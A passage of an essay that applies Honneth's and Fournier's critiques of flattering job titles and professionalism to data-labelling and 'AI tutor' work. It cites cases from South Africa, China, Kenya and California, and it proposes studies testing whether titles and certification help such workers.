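In "Recognition as Ideology" (2007), Honneth argues that esteem can be used against the people who receive it. Societies once praised the good housewife and the heroic soldier. The praise was often sincere and gave people real self-respect, so a critic can't simply call it a lie, but it also encouraged them to accept their position willingly. Honneth tests such praise by asking whether institutions provide the material conditions that would make it true. He doubts that they do when companies address employees as entrepreneurs of their own labour, since many of these employees have little choice about the insecurity that comes with this role.

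The same test applies to the title "AI tutor". A human tutor usually decides how to explain something and can see whether the pupil has understood. The title would be accurate if a company let its AI tutors challenge the guidelines, paid them to prepare, and told them what happened to their corrections. Mushro cites an investigation of the platform Mindrift in South Africa. Mindrift advertised for large numbers of tutors and trainers, but many who joined found "one big waiting game". For them the title was ideological in Honneth's sense, because it was flattering but they lacked the conditions that would have made it accurate.

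The sociologist Valérie Fournier gives a different warning in "The Appeal to 'Professionalism' as a Disciplinary Mechanism" (1999). She noticed that companies had begun to use the language of professionalism for jobs not traditionally counted as professions. Professionals are supposed to supervise themselves and meet high standards. An employer who persuades staff to see themselves as professionals can control them from a distance, and perhaps get extra effort without paying for it.

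Unpaid training looks like a good example. Milagros Miceli told AlgorithmWatch that outsourcing firms "give the impression that training is a form of qualification", as if it were a benefit, but she says the skills are mostly useless outside the project. The workers don't seem to have believed this impression either. None of those interviewed saw the job as a career, and one called it "a desperate way to get some money". They did the training because they couldn't get tasks without it. Outlier had a timer and control over who got work, so it didn't need them to feel like professionals.

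Fournier's argument fits people who still hope for a career. *China's AI boom depends on an army of exploited student interns* (Dying for an iPhone, 2023) reports that Chinese vocational schools advertised labelling internships as a way to get ahead, and that students needed the internships to graduate. The students said the work was no different from an assembly line. The promise of advancement may have helped to recruit them, but the work didn't match it.

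### Standards that workers can use

The best reply to Honneth and Fournier is that an empty title can become useful later. Once a state has published what a level-three trainer should know, a worker can cite that standard. If Kenya had public grades for moderation, the Teleperformance moderator whose job title included an unexplained "grade A" could have asked why her duties and her pay didn't match. With a certificate, she could also show her next employer what she can do without breaking a confidentiality agreement by revealing whose posts she reviewed. In CGTN's *China releases new national standards for high-tech professionals* (2021), the personnel director of a Chinese robot company similarly compared new technical standards in general to "a label or a flag" that lets employers recognise someone's abilities.

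However, workers need some way to insist on the standard. China permits only one trade union federation, under the Communist Party's leadership, so labellers can't form an independent union to demand pay by grade. The Shanghai union's night class may well help its students pass the exam, but it doesn't help them negotiate afterwards. In California, McKinney's claim rests partly on the $25 an hour that he says the company promised him, and a specific rate is much easier to enforce than a respectful job title.

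Professional status can even cost workers overtime pay, because American law does not require it for many salaried professionals. Courts look at a worker's duties and salary, not just the title, so data workers who won recognition as professionals would want to check whether they were still entitled to overtime.

Three comparisons would do a lot to settle the question, and the simplest would test the job title. A platform could advertise the same job at random as "AI tutor" or "data annotator", ask applicants for the lowest rate they would accept, and then record how many unpaid hours they worked. If the "tutors" accepted lower pay or worked more unpaid hours, Honneth and Fournier would have good reason to worry.

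The second study would use Shanghai's exam results. People who narrowly passed and people who narrowly failed probably have similar abilities, so a difference in their pay and contracts two years later would mostly be due to the certificate. The researchers would have to analyse data labellers separately, because a newspaper proofreader's raise would not show that the certificate helps labellers. Even a clear gain for certified labellers might come at the expense of uncertified ones, if employers favoured certified workers without increasing total pay.

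To find out whether certification helps the whole occupation, researchers would need to compare places. In 2026, China named 32 more cities as pilot areas for data labelling, and the government wants public bodies to buy more labelling services. Some of these cities, chosen at random, could require their contractors to pay labellers according to their certified level, while the rest could offer certificates with no rule about pay. Researchers could then track wages, hours and job losses among all labellers in both groups, including people like Zhang who are paid by the box.
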